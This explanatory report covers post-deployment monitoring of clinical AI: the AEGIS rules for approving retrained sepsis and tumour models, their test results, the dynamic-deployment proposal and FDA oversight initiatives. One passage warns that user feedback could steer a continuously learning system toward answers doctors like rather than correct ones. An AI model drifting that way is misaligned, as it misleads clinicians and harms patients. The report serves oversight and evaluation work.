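*AEGIS*, the source of the drift score tested on two hospitals, sets explicit rules for choosing a response to an alarm. It draws partly on predetermined change control plans, for which the FDA issued final guidance in August 2025. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes how it may modify an AI system and what tests a new version must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release versions that meet it without a new application. Like investigators in an adaptive trial, the manufacturer commits to the possible changes beforehand.

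The rules decide whether to release a retrained version and, separately, whether the version in use is still safe. These are the main ones for a model that predicts sepsis, applied in order until one fits:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject the new version | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Send it for clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below the first approved version's |
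| Approve it with closer monitoring | 30–70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve it | None of the above |
| Raise an alarm about the version in use (checked separately) | Sensitivity on new data below 65% or at least 2–3 points below its earlier level, or more than 90% of inputs have shifted |

The researchers tested the rules on an initial model and ten retrained versions, using 4,067 patients whose records they had not used in training. The first six versions had sensitivities of 72–75%, and the rules approved them all. The researchers then designed five batches of data to trigger the other decisions. For example, they corrupted the data in the last batch. Sensitivity fell to 43%, and the rules rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the old one. These tests show that the software can produce every decision,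 but not how often it would make the right one in a hospital.

The software also approved the ninth version, which should have gone to clinical review under the rules. That version's sensitivity was 69.7%, 2.6 points below the first version's 72.3%. The eighth version had gone to review for a fall of only 2.1 points.

The 1.5-point tolerance is probably too fine for the data. Sensitivity depends only on patients who had sepsis. If they made up 8.8% of the test patients, as in the first training set, there were about 360 of them, and 1.5 points is about five patients. *AEGIS* recommends confidence intervals instead of simple cut-offs when there are fewer than about 500 results. The researchers thought 4,067 patients were enough to do without intervals, but for sensitivity the relevant number was about 360. The researchers describe all the thresholds as illustrative.

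A second test used real changes in the data and a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. The model was scored from 0 to 1 on how well its outlines overlapped with experts' outlines. When the researchers began adding pre-surgery scans to the training data, the score on newly arriving scans rose from 0.84 to 0.93. On a fixed set of post-treatment scans, it rose briefly to 0.742, then fell to 0.698. The last five versions were rejected under the rules because they scored lower on the fixed set than the last approved version. An auditor who looked only at new scans would have thought the model was improving.

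If the rules reject the new version and raise an alarm about the old one, the hospital has no acceptable version to run. *AEGIS* treats this as the most serious outcome. The hospital would need a plan for doing the work without the system.

### Deployment as a continuous trial

*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes that some AI systems keep learning while in use, with the deployment run as an adaptive trial. Hospitals now usually freeze a model before they deploy it. Under this proposal, called dynamic deployment, developers would keep adjusting the model, its instructions, the screens staff use and the staff's training in response to feedback such as readmission rates, expert reviews and the time doctors spend on each note. They would judge the whole arrangement by its results for patients.

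Rosenthal and colleagues cite the continual reassessment method as a precedent, in which each patient's side effects help to choose the next patient's dose. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because in a dose-finding trial the drug stays the same and the investigators' estimates change, so every patient's result remains useful. If the AI system keeps changing, results from an earlier version may not apply to the current one, which is why Dolin and colleagues warned of a moving target.

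The proposal also allows deployments without a control group, which would leave the system's effect on patients uncertain. User feedback could steer a system towards answers that doctors like rather than answers that are right. An independent monthly audit would help detect this, as long as its reviewers' readings did not also serve as training data.

Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Patient outcomes are the most important feedback but may be the hardest to collect. Many leading language models belong to companies that do not let hospitals modify them, and hospitals may hesitate while the law on liability is unsettled. Rosenthal and colleagues also think the approach would help less with predictable tasks such as diagnosis from images, and that its risks might outweigh its benefits in surgical robots or systems that work without human supervision. Sorting pathology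 reports is also a predictable task, so the registry would probably gain little from a model that never stops changing.

### What regulators and professional bodies require

In the review that Dolin and colleagues cite, only 9% of AI healthcare tools came with a plan for any of this, although hospitals may monitor some of the others themselves.

None of the recent British and American monitoring initiatives sets a binding statistical rule for raising an alarm. The Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to list their AI tools and monitor how staff use them, whether they fit into the department's work, and how accurate they are. It leaves the frequency of audits, the sample size and the thresholds for action to local meetings. This lets a department match its checks to the risk, but many departments have no statistician to work out how often a threshold would give a false alarm.

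In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on "practical approaches" to measuring how AI devices perform in use (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The American Hospital Association replied that oversight should focus on higher-risk devices, fit existing rules and take account of hospitals' limited resources (24x7, *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

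The FDA (2026) followed in August with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, and invited comments on topics including monitoring after release. It received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One came from ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group, which wanted manufacturers to be accountable for their devices and supported predetermined change control plans (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

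A discussion paper only gathers opinions, so any firm requirements would have to come later. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in fiscal year 2027 the FDA aims to finalise its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use and to draft guidance on generative AI. By contrast, its draft guidance on Bayesian drug trials already describes how to choose a decision threshold.

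The FDA has also hired ECRI to help develop a way to track AI devices in hospitals. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December, two weeks after Schabacker described it at a conference and invited hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, a doctor's blog post (Yesil, 2026), reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards.

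Data from many hospitals could reveal problems that the FDA's existing incident reports miss. *AEGIS* cites a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices, which found that the reporting system can't capture drift because drift is not in itself an adverse event. A doctor may report one missed cancer, but nobody can detect a fall in accuracy from 98% to 94% without counting errors across many patients.
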